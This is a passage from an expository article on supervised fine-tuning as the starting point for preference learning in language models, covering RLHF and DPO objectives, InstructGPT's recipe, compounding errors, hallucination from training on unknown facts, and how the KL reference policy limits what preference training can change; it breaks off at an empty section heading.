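# Weaknesses of Supervised Fine-Tuning as a Basis for Preference Learning in Language Models

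## How demonstration training and preference training fit together

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to imitate demonstrations, which are written answers to prompts. Developers usually run it after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and before preference learning, in which the model learns from judgements that one answer is better than another. SFT produces a usable assistant by itself, but it also supplies the preference stage with its starting model, the reference against which changes to that model are measured and, in most recipes, the answers that judges compare. Faults in the demonstrations can therefore remain in the finished assistant even when the later judgements are sound.

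### From text predictor to assistant

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling one token after another produces text. A base model, which has only been pre-trained, continues whatever text it receives. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completing "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continuing to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which had been post-trained, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. A base model asked for the capital of France may reply with more questions about capitals, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training data, as the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026)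 explains.

SFT changes this with demonstrations. A demonstration is a prompt $x$ with a written answer $y^*$, whether a person or another model wrote it. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ stand for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^*)}\ \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

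where $y^*_t$ is the $t$-th token of the demonstrated answer and $y^*_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Lowering the loss raises the probability of each demonstrated token, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens so far. This is the pre-training loss on different data, with one change that the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter describes: developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. The data also carry a chat template, a set of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In the chapter's own exercise, a small OLMo 2 base model rambles and repeats the prompt at the start of training, and after a few hundred steps it answers concisely and stops.

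*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) relates supervised fine-tuning to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a machine copies an expert's actions without any reward signal. The loss does not measure how good an answer is. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) made this criticism before chat assistants were common, pointing out that likelihood training treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as errors of the same kind.

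### Learning from comparisons

A preference comparison records that, for prompt $x$, a judge chose answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$. People often find this easier than writing a good answer themselves. To train on such records, researchers need an assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and most use the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer winning depends on the gap between the two scores:

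$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can measure only relative quality.

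A reward model $r_\phi$ estimates these scores. It is a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that returns a single number. They fit it to a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of comparisons by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_\phi(x,y_l)\,-\,r_\phi(x,y_w)}\right)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the judge's choice, and it falls as the winner's score pulls ahead of the loser's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model, which reinforcement learning calls a policy, then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. The usual choice of algorithm in early work was PPO, proximal policy optimisation. The objective includes a charge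 for moving away from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

$$\max_\theta\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average, over answers that the trained model writes, of how much more probable each answer is under that model than under the reference:

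$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference policy agree exactly. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the penalty lowers its reward by $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

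In all these formulas, β is the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy. Some papers use β for the inverse of this weight, so readers need to invert those values before comparing them. Even then, β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, because doubling both β and every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model or fresh samples. The KL-penalised objective has a known best policy for any reward, and turning that relation round expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities. With $s_\theta(x,y)$ standing for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, substituting that expression into the Bradley-Terry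 model gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The two logarithms measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer relative to the reference policy. Both are zero at the start, when the model being trained is identical to the reference policy. After that, training depends only on the difference between them, and the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly have the largest effect on the weights.

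### InstructGPT, the recipe that set the pattern

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), made it standard to train on demonstrations first and then on preferences. Later developers have changed most of the quantities it used, but InstructGPT remains the best-documented early case.

The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They wrote demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts. They had written 11,295 of these prompts themselves, and customers had supplied the other 1,430. This count overstates the variety of the prompts, because the researchers built several training examples from one instruction by pairing it with different samples of worked examples. The demonstrations were also short, with half of those for the contractors' own prompts at 18 tokens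 or fewer. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts, mostly from customers. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the comparisons far outnumbered the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning used another 31,144 customer prompts, without human labels.

OpenAI trained its SFT models for 16 epochs (passes through the demonstrations), even though the loss on held-out demonstrations showed overfitting after one. Ouyang and colleagues kept training because both the reward model's scores and human ratings improved with more epochs. Even in this first large case, loss on held-out demonstrations was a poor guide to what people preferred. They picked the final SFT models by reward-model score.

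The researchers compared InstructGPT with the 16-epoch models, but they started reinforcement learning from separate models trained for two epochs with 10% pre-training text mixed in. They also used these two-epoch models as the reference policy. They had tried one and two epochs with various amounts of pre-training text; only the 10% mixture stood out, though the result seemed insensitive to the exact choice. InstructGPT therefore offers no evidence that a heavily trained SFT model makes a good starting point for preference learning. The penalty weight β mattered more, with human ratings best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and at 2.

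Contractors preferred answers from the preference-trained, 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of an SFT-only model of the same size 73% of the time, and to those of the base model, GPT-3, 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly. Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had found the same pattern in summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Part of such gains can be superficial, though, as longer summaries accounted for about a third of the larger feedback model's gain over supervised training.

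The experiments show that adding a preference stage to an SFT stage of the quality tested improved the answers by the standards of the people judging them. Neither result isolates the advantage of comparisons over demonstrations. InstructGPT's training used judgements and prompts that its SFT baseline's did not, and nobody tested how much the baseline would have improved if contractors had spent the same hours writing more demonstrations.

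Training recipes have since come to use more data and more stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the recipe of the open OLMo 3 models, used 2.1 million SFT examples and then 150,000 preference pairs. *WildTrace* (2026), which also worked with OLMo 3, ran two epochs of SFT and one of DPO before a final round of reinforcement learning. Models now write much of the data that contractors once wrote. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems usually repeat the stages because developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

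### Why the demonstrations came first

Part of the reason was that few customers sent GPT-3 anything resembling an instruction when OpenAI began, because a base model handled instructions badly, so contractors had to write the first prompts. OpenAI put an early SFT model trained on those prompts online in 2021, and the prompts customers sent it filled the later datasets.

Demonstrations also teach the format efficiently. According to the RLHF Book, most later steps, from collecting comparisons to reinforcement learning, require a model with a basic ability to follow instructions. Sebastian Raschka, a writer on machine learning, similarly argues that scarce comparisons should not be used to teach a model where to end its answer. An SFT model's answers are plausible enough that a judge has to weigh real differences between them, which teaches more than a choice between a good answer and gibberish.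 Because the model already behaves tolerably, it is also a stable starting point for later training and a useful reference for the trained model to stay close to.

Developers can also use the SFT model as a baseline to see what preference training changed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used OLMo 3's checkpoints in this way and found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage. The fault grew mainly in that stage, so better demonstrations alone might not have prevented it.

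Raschka notes that preference objectives do not mathematically require an SFT stage first. They require a starting model and, usually, a reference policy, and SFT is the customary way to get both.

### What the preference stage inherits

Four things pass from the SFT model to preference learning. The most obvious is the starting weights. Habits learned from the demonstrations remain until the comparisons discourage them, and a habit that no comparison addresses may stay. The reward model often starts from the same weights. OpenAI's final reward model for InstructGPT instead started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language tasks, though the researchers got similar results when they started from the SFT model.

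A frozen copy of the SFT model also becomes the reference policy. The KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so it is as large for unlearning a bad habit as for unlearning a good one if the probabilities shift equally.

In the standard procedure, the SFT model writes the answers that judges compare. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from supervised models, and some used answers from models already trained by reinforcement learning. If every answer to a prompt shares a flaw, no ranking of those answers can penalise it. Recent recipes depend less on the SFT model for answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that some of OLMo 2's pairs were sampled from development versions of its SFT models. For part of OLMo 3's pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 other open models. Answers sampled from the model being trained are on-policy data, and answers from any other source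 are off-policy. Demonstrations are almost always off-policy. Pairs sampled from the SFT model are on-policy when DPO begins and become less so as training changes the weights.

RLHF depends on SFT in a further way that DPO does not, because the model has to find better answers by sampling them, and the first samples come from the SFT model. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one answer. A kind of answer that the starting model produces once in a million attempts would most likely never be sampled in that many episodes, and so never rewarded. Researchers call the probability that a model gives to good answers its coverage. SFT can lower coverage, for instance by narrowing the range of answers the model gives.

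### Checkable rewards and pass@k

Much of the recent evidence on these dependencies comes from a neighbouring method. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. *Select and Improve* (2026) sets the problem up in its simplest form: SFT on demonstrations, then reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. The standard measure of what a model can reach by sampling is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) estimates the figure by drawing $n \geq k$ answers, counting the $c$ that pass, and averaging over problems:

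$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

RLHF uses the same kind of update, in which the model samples answers and training reinforces those that score well. This similarity is a plausible reason to expect results about which answers a starting model can find, or how quickly its answers stop varying, to carry over to preference learning. Those results apply less directly to DPO, which doesn't sample new answers during training.

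The comparison breaks down because the rewards differ. Lambert contrasts a checker's exact reward with the learned proxy in RLHF, where the main danger is over-optimisation, in which the model finds answers that score well without being better. Starting closer to the SFT model can protect against that danger, a benefit that experiments with an exact checker will tend to miss. Pass@k also has no direct counterpart, since a request for advice or a short story has no answer key. Developers still use preferences for such requests. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, reserves its RLHF stage for open-ended quality that no program can verify, where the score comes from a reward model that can be wrong.

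## What imitation teaches besides the intended behaviour

A model can pick up faults during SFT, before any judge compares its answers. The loss has no term that specifically penalises bad answers, and it trains the model on text that someone else wrote. The demonstrations may also contain facts the model never learned in pre-training, or display skills it lacks. Preference comparisons could in principle partly correct each of these faults, but the evidence that they do is uneven.

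### No term for bad answers

At each position in a demonstration, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Writing $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$, the gradient of the SFT loss at that position is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{\partial z_v} = \pi_\theta(v \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}[v = y^*_t]$$

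where the last term is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. A training step raises the logit of the demonstrated token and lowers the rest in proportion to the probability they already have. Nothing in that step separates an invented fact from a harmless synonym, which is the weakness that Stiennon and colleagues criticised. A complete bad answer never enters the calculation, so its probability changes only as a side effect of training on good ones.

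Fine-tuning on preferred replies can also make rejected replies more probable. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected reply. They trained only on the chosen replies, but the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies rose together, and some rejected replies ended up more probable than the chosen ones. This probably happens because both replies are turns in a conversation with an assistant, on the same subject and in a similar register, so a model that learns to produce one also gets better at producing the other.

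A base model gives almost any assistant-style reply a low probability, so the rise isn't harmful in itself. Preference learning depends on the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected replies, and training on the chosen ones did little to widen it. The pilot measured probabilities in one small model, so it doesn't establish how often the trained model would write a bad reply.

Preference comparisons add a term that SFT lacks, one that penalises a rejected answer. The DPO loss includes the rejected answer with the opposite sign to the preferred one, and Hong and colleagues' method, ORPO, adds a penalty on the rejected answer to the SFT loss. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, makes a more general argument for negative feedback. A careless teacher who only shows examples can leave out those that would rule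 out a wrong hypothesis. The teacher can no longer mislead the learner in this way if the learner can propose answers and be told which are wrong. For instance, if every demonstration is both long and thorough, the demonstrations fit the rule "write at length" as well as the rule "be thorough". A judge who rejects a padded answer shows that length alone is not enough.

Training on comparisons makes the good answer in each training pair more likely relative to the bad one, because the loss measures their relative probability. This doesn't guarantee that the bad answer becomes less likely in absolute terms, since the DPO loss can fall while both probabilities rise or both fall. InstructGPT's win rate over its SFT baseline can't show how much of the gain came from suppressing bad answers.

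### Continuing its own text

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, but in use it has to predict from tokens it generated itself. One odd choice can lead to text unlike any demonstration, where the model is more likely to make another. Researchers call this exposure bias or compounding error, and they studied it in robots and self-driving cars before applying the idea to language.

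The classical bound comes from Ross and Bagnell in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate it for an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation. Let $H$ be the number of steps, here tokens, and let $R$ be the largest total reward available. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average chance per step that the imitator chooses differently from the expert, measured in situations the expert reaches. If $J$ is the expected total reward, then, up to a constant factor,

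$$J(\pi^{\mathrm{expert}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; R\,H\,\varepsilon$$

When every step can earn up to one point, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows with the square of the length.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each token. Each correct token scores one point, but a mistake makes that token and all later ones score zero. An answer of 100 tokens then loses 4.9 points on average, and an answer of 1,000 tokens loses about 368, which is 75 times as much for ten times the length. If the model could recover immediately after each mistake, the average losses would be 0.1 points and 1 point.

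The quadratic growth is less inevitable than the bound suggests. Foster and colleagues analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss SFT uses. Adding up log-probabilities over tokens gives the log-probability of the whole answer, so minimising the loss fits the distribution of complete answers and not only of single steps. For $n$ demonstrations from a deterministic expert and a finite set $\Pi$ of policies the learner could choose from, they prove that

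$$J(\pi^{\mathrm{expert}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

The older analysis had an extra factor of $H$ here. The loss now grows in proportion to length when each token is worth a point, and doesn't grow with length when the maximum reward for the whole answer is fixed. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators trained this way did no worse over longer episodes when the researchers held the total reward fixed. Small text-generation tests gave broadly the same result, though less clearly.

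The guarantee requires the same parameters to govern every step, as they do in a language model, because otherwise the factor of $H$ returns. The bound above also requires a deterministic expert, but people who write demonstrations would word the same answer differently on another day. When experts vary and each step is worth a point, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, although it becomes linear if single mistakes are easy to recover from. Most importantly, $\Pi$ must contain the expert's policy, so the model must be able to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly.

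Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied imitation when no available model exactly matches the demonstrator. They give cases in which the best available model is within a small distance $\varepsilon^2$ of the demonstrator's distribution over complete answers of $H$ tokens, yet next-token training picks a model whose distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to the maximum possible distance. They also prove that no objective that sums a loss over tokens can avoid a factor of order $H$ in the worst case. Another estimator does better with the same data but is impractical to compute. One of their examples of such a mismatch is distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student, a method developers now use to produce many demonstrations. These worst-case theorems don't measure how quickly a particular assistant's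 errors compound.

Preference learning could help because judges assess text that the model wrote itself, including what it wrote after making a mistake. RLHF samples such text throughout training, while DPO gets this benefit only from pairs that resemble the model's own output. In both cases, the feedback is less detailed than in the classical remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert supplies the right action at every step the learner reaches. A preference comparison records only which of two whole answers the judge preferred, so the training algorithm has to infer which tokens mattered.

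It is unclear how much of the gain from RLHF comes from this source. InstructGPT's preference stage changed both the text the model trained on and the kind of feedback it received, so its results can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Facts the model does not know

Even correct demonstrations can teach a model to make things up. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. One demonstration might give "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars. If the model learned this in pre-training, the demonstration teaches it to state facts it has learned. Another might give "Solo" as the title of the Han Solo spin-off. If the model hasn't learned that fact, the demonstration teaches it to produce a plausible title without having learned the real one. The person writing the demonstrations can't tell the two cases apart because nobody has a list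 of the facts the model has learned.

Goldberg also argues that memorising one answer the model doesn't know does little harm. But developers want the model to generalise, and it learns from such examples to answer whether or not it knows. Writing "I don't know" into the demonstrations can instead teach a model to withhold things it does know.

In a comment on Goldberg's post, one reader objected that SFT models hallucinated less than preference-trained ones in InstructGPT's evaluation. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. The evaluation covered tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, whereas Schulman's argument is about questions the model answers from memory.

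Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this argument in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions generated from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten sets of worked examples, collecting the most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the model on questions it had not trained on.

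The damage depended on the length of training. The model fitted unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best validation accuracy, after five to ten epochs, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 epochs the model had memorised everything, and the unknown examples clearly lowered its accuracy. The accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8%, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions the base model had always answered correctly.

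Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a regression, in which $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted, as shares of the training set:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

When half of a dataset is unknown to the model, the formula predicts that memorising that half lowers accuracy by about four points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Similar but smaller effects appeared on types of question absent from training. The study covered only one model and one-line answers.

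Later work has reproduced the effect but disputed its cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Training without the unknown facts produced no such drop.

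To find out why learning new facts can make a model less accurate on facts it already knew, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented places and the countries these supposedly belong to. Some names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others were random identifiers. Training on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while training on a million random identifiers lowered it by no more than four. The two losses should have been equal if the harm came simply from practice at answering without knowledge. With 10,000 places, the loss rose steadily as the invented names became more like real ones in the base model's internal representations. They conclude that new facts mostly overwrite similar old ones.

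This counts against Schulman's account as an explanation of forgetting, which is what the experiment measured. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman's claim also covers questions the model could never answer, and good evidence supports the behavioural account for those questions.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions chosen so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model drifted towards B and C, while on familiar ones it still favoured the right letter. Likewise, when the researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply as new questions became less familiar.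 When they put the same number of these labels on randomly chosen questions, the model gave the reply about equally often whether or not it was likely to know the answer.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested which demonstrations do the most harm. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a model some of these biographies before SFT so that they could control what it knew. They then made one attribute entirely unknown in the SFT data. After only three epochs, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the model did know, so the problem isn't confined to very long training. A small set of examples in which every fact of one type was unknown did more damage than the same number mixed with known facts of that type. Adding a few known facts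 late in training repaired much of the damage.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each demonstrated answer in ordinary assistant data into separate claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall each claim when asked in several ways. They then trained three models on the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only the share of known claims among the factual ones they kept. On 500 requests for biographies, a fact-checking program found support for 51.8% of the claims made by the model trained only on known claims, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Making half the claims known therefore gave almost no improvement over none, unlike the linear pattern in the 2024 study.

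The three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet the first declined 214 of the 500 biographies and the others 13 and 4. This fits what Kang and colleagues found with randomly placed labels. Refusals seem to teach a model to recognise what it doesn't know only if the other demonstrations don't also show it answering when it doesn't know. But the cautious model produced fewer supported claims in total, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the half-known model. The answers trained on unknown claims were somewhat shorter, a difference the researchers could not remove.

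### Rewarding "I don't know"

Schulman's remedy was to demonstrate how to hedge, then use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to do it. Demonstrations alone can partly teach this. Gekhman and colleagues used "I don't know" as the new label for the half of a training set whose answers the model did not know. The trained model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and further training no longer lowered that accuracy. It answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that always answered, so it also withheld some answers it would have got right. This method requires developers to test beforehand whether the model knows the answer to each training example. Reinforcement learning avoids that step by scoring whatever the model writes.

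Kang and colleagues showed that scoring can teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions when a program can check its answers. They gave the model 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, but learned to abstain when abstaining scored 0. In the second case, if $p$ is the chance of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when $2p - 3(1-p) > 0$, or $p$ is above 60%.

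Comparisons can express the same order, with a right answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer, but they determine the gaps between the scores less directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model would reproduce Kang and colleagues' scores only if judges preferred a right answer to "I don't know" 88% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 95% of the time. The point at which a model should stop guessing would then depend on how consistently judges choose, rather than on how serious a mistake is. Schulman raised a similar concern about OpenAI's reward model, which predicted the better answer but gave no useful signal of how much better it was. Judges also miss errors when they lack the information to check a claim.

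Reward models can have the same fault as the SFT model. Kang and colleagues trained reward models for long answers on scores from an automatic fact-checker rather than on human preferences. One was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, many of which contained correct facts that were unfamiliar to it, and it overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects. Another was trained on answers from its own base model, whose statements on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, and it did not overrate them. Reinforcement learning raised the share of true facts in biographies from 47% to 53% with the first reward model and to 64% with the second.

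The closest evidence on comparisons comes from Becker and colleagues, who used the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B to test the model after each stage of training. The questions in their second test, WildHalu, cover 500 real people, places and things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

| OLMo 3 7B after | Biographies refused, of 500 | Supported claims in biographies | Share of biography claims supported | Share of WildHalu claims supported |
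|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |

The DPO stage taught the model to decline many biographies. It made about a quarter fewer checkable claims than the SFT model, but more correct ones. Comparisons can therefore repair part of this fault, even when most of their data serve other purposes, but they repaired none of it on WildHalu. Becker and colleagues trained their own model from the same base, using only SFT on demonstrations trimmed to known claims. It reached 82.7% on WildHalu and 47.3% on biographies, where it scored slightly above the DPO checkpoint and below the final one. The two recipes used different prompts and amounts of data, and nobody has yet tested whether trimmed demonstrations followed by comparisons would combine the gains.

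### Copying a stronger model's style

In early 2023, developers began fine-tuning open base models on answers from OpenAI's models, hoping to reproduce ChatGPT cheaply. Stanford's Alpaca was the best-known example. Schulman and Goldberg both predicted problems. Goldberg argued that the student model would learn to follow instructions, but also to state facts that only the teacher model had learned, and perhaps to decline questions that only the teacher could not answer. Gudibande and colleagues challenged the practice that year in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which also mentions the conjecture that Gekhman and colleagues later tested.

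Later measurements partly support the predictions. Kaplan and colleagues trained their small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Its answers became more appealing to an automatic judge, which preferred them to a reference model's in 38.8% of cases before SFT and 50.5% after four epochs. Over the full run, the model's knowledge declined slightly, with accuracy on a set of facts related to the training data falling from 82.0% to 79.5%.

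The decline was avoidable. When training also penalised the model for drifting from a lightly tuned copy of itself, the model scored 52.3% with the judge and 85.2% on the facts. Imitation therefore need not damage a student's knowledge, but the penalty only protects what the student already knows and doesn't add what the teacher knows.

More demonstrations don't close the gap in knowledge either. Becker and colleagues compared Qwen 3 4B trained on about 3,500 crowd-written conversations with the same model trained on Tülu 3's far larger SFT collection, some of which stronger models had written. The larger collection raised the score on a test of following precise instructions from 57.5% to 71.7%, and pass@10 on a coding test from 83.8% to 89.3%, but the share of supported claims in biographies stayed about the same, at 34.4% against 36.0%.

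The coding result suggests that SFT teaches more than style. Gekhman and colleagues also question the "superficial alignment" hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning teaches little beyond format because pre-training has already supplied the knowledge. In their tests, the choice of examples affected accuracy even though the format stayed the same. Training on facts the base model recalled only some of the time brought accuracy on other such facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it always recalled. Demonstrations seem able to make partly learned knowledge more reliable, but they are a poor way to add new knowledge.

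Comparing answers corrects empty style only if the judge recognises it. Kaplan and colleagues' automatic judge favoured the model whose factual accuracy had fallen, and preference learning from such judgements would reinforce the fault. Human judges can make the same mistake, and Schulman described RLHF as relying on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Judges who check claims can make a model more cautious, as the experiments on abstention suggest. But they can give it a skill its teacher had only if it sometimes produces an answer that shows the skill and they prefer that answer.

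## How the reference policy holds preference learning back

Preference learning can leave the worse of two answers more probable, even when the SFT model sometimes writes the better one and judges prefer it. This can happen because the KL penalty makes the final probabilities depend on the SFT model's probabilities as well as the judges' votes. A short derivation shows how the two combine and how large a majority of judges is needed to reverse a wrong ranking learned from the demonstrations.

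### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is a sum over all possible answers:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

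Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Putting this back into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. DPO optimizes toward the same policy, because its loss comes from this relation between reward and probability.

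Preference learning multiplies an answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward. An answer with a reference probability of zero therefore keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the SFT model, so preference learning does not weaken a habit from the demonstrations that makes no difference to the reward.

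A softmax never gives a token zero probability, so in practice the problem concerns answers that are very improbable. Cha and Cho (2025) stress in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that the penalty on such an answer grows without limit as its reference probability approaches zero. The growth is slow, however, because it is logarithmic. If training raised an answer's probability from $10^{-20}$ to one half, the penalty would take about 4.5 points off its reward at β = 0.1, and about 45 points at β = 1. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a three-point lead already means that 95% of judges prefer the answer, so a 4.5-point penalty is hard to overcome and a 45-point penalty is practically impossible to overcome.

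### How large a majority it takes

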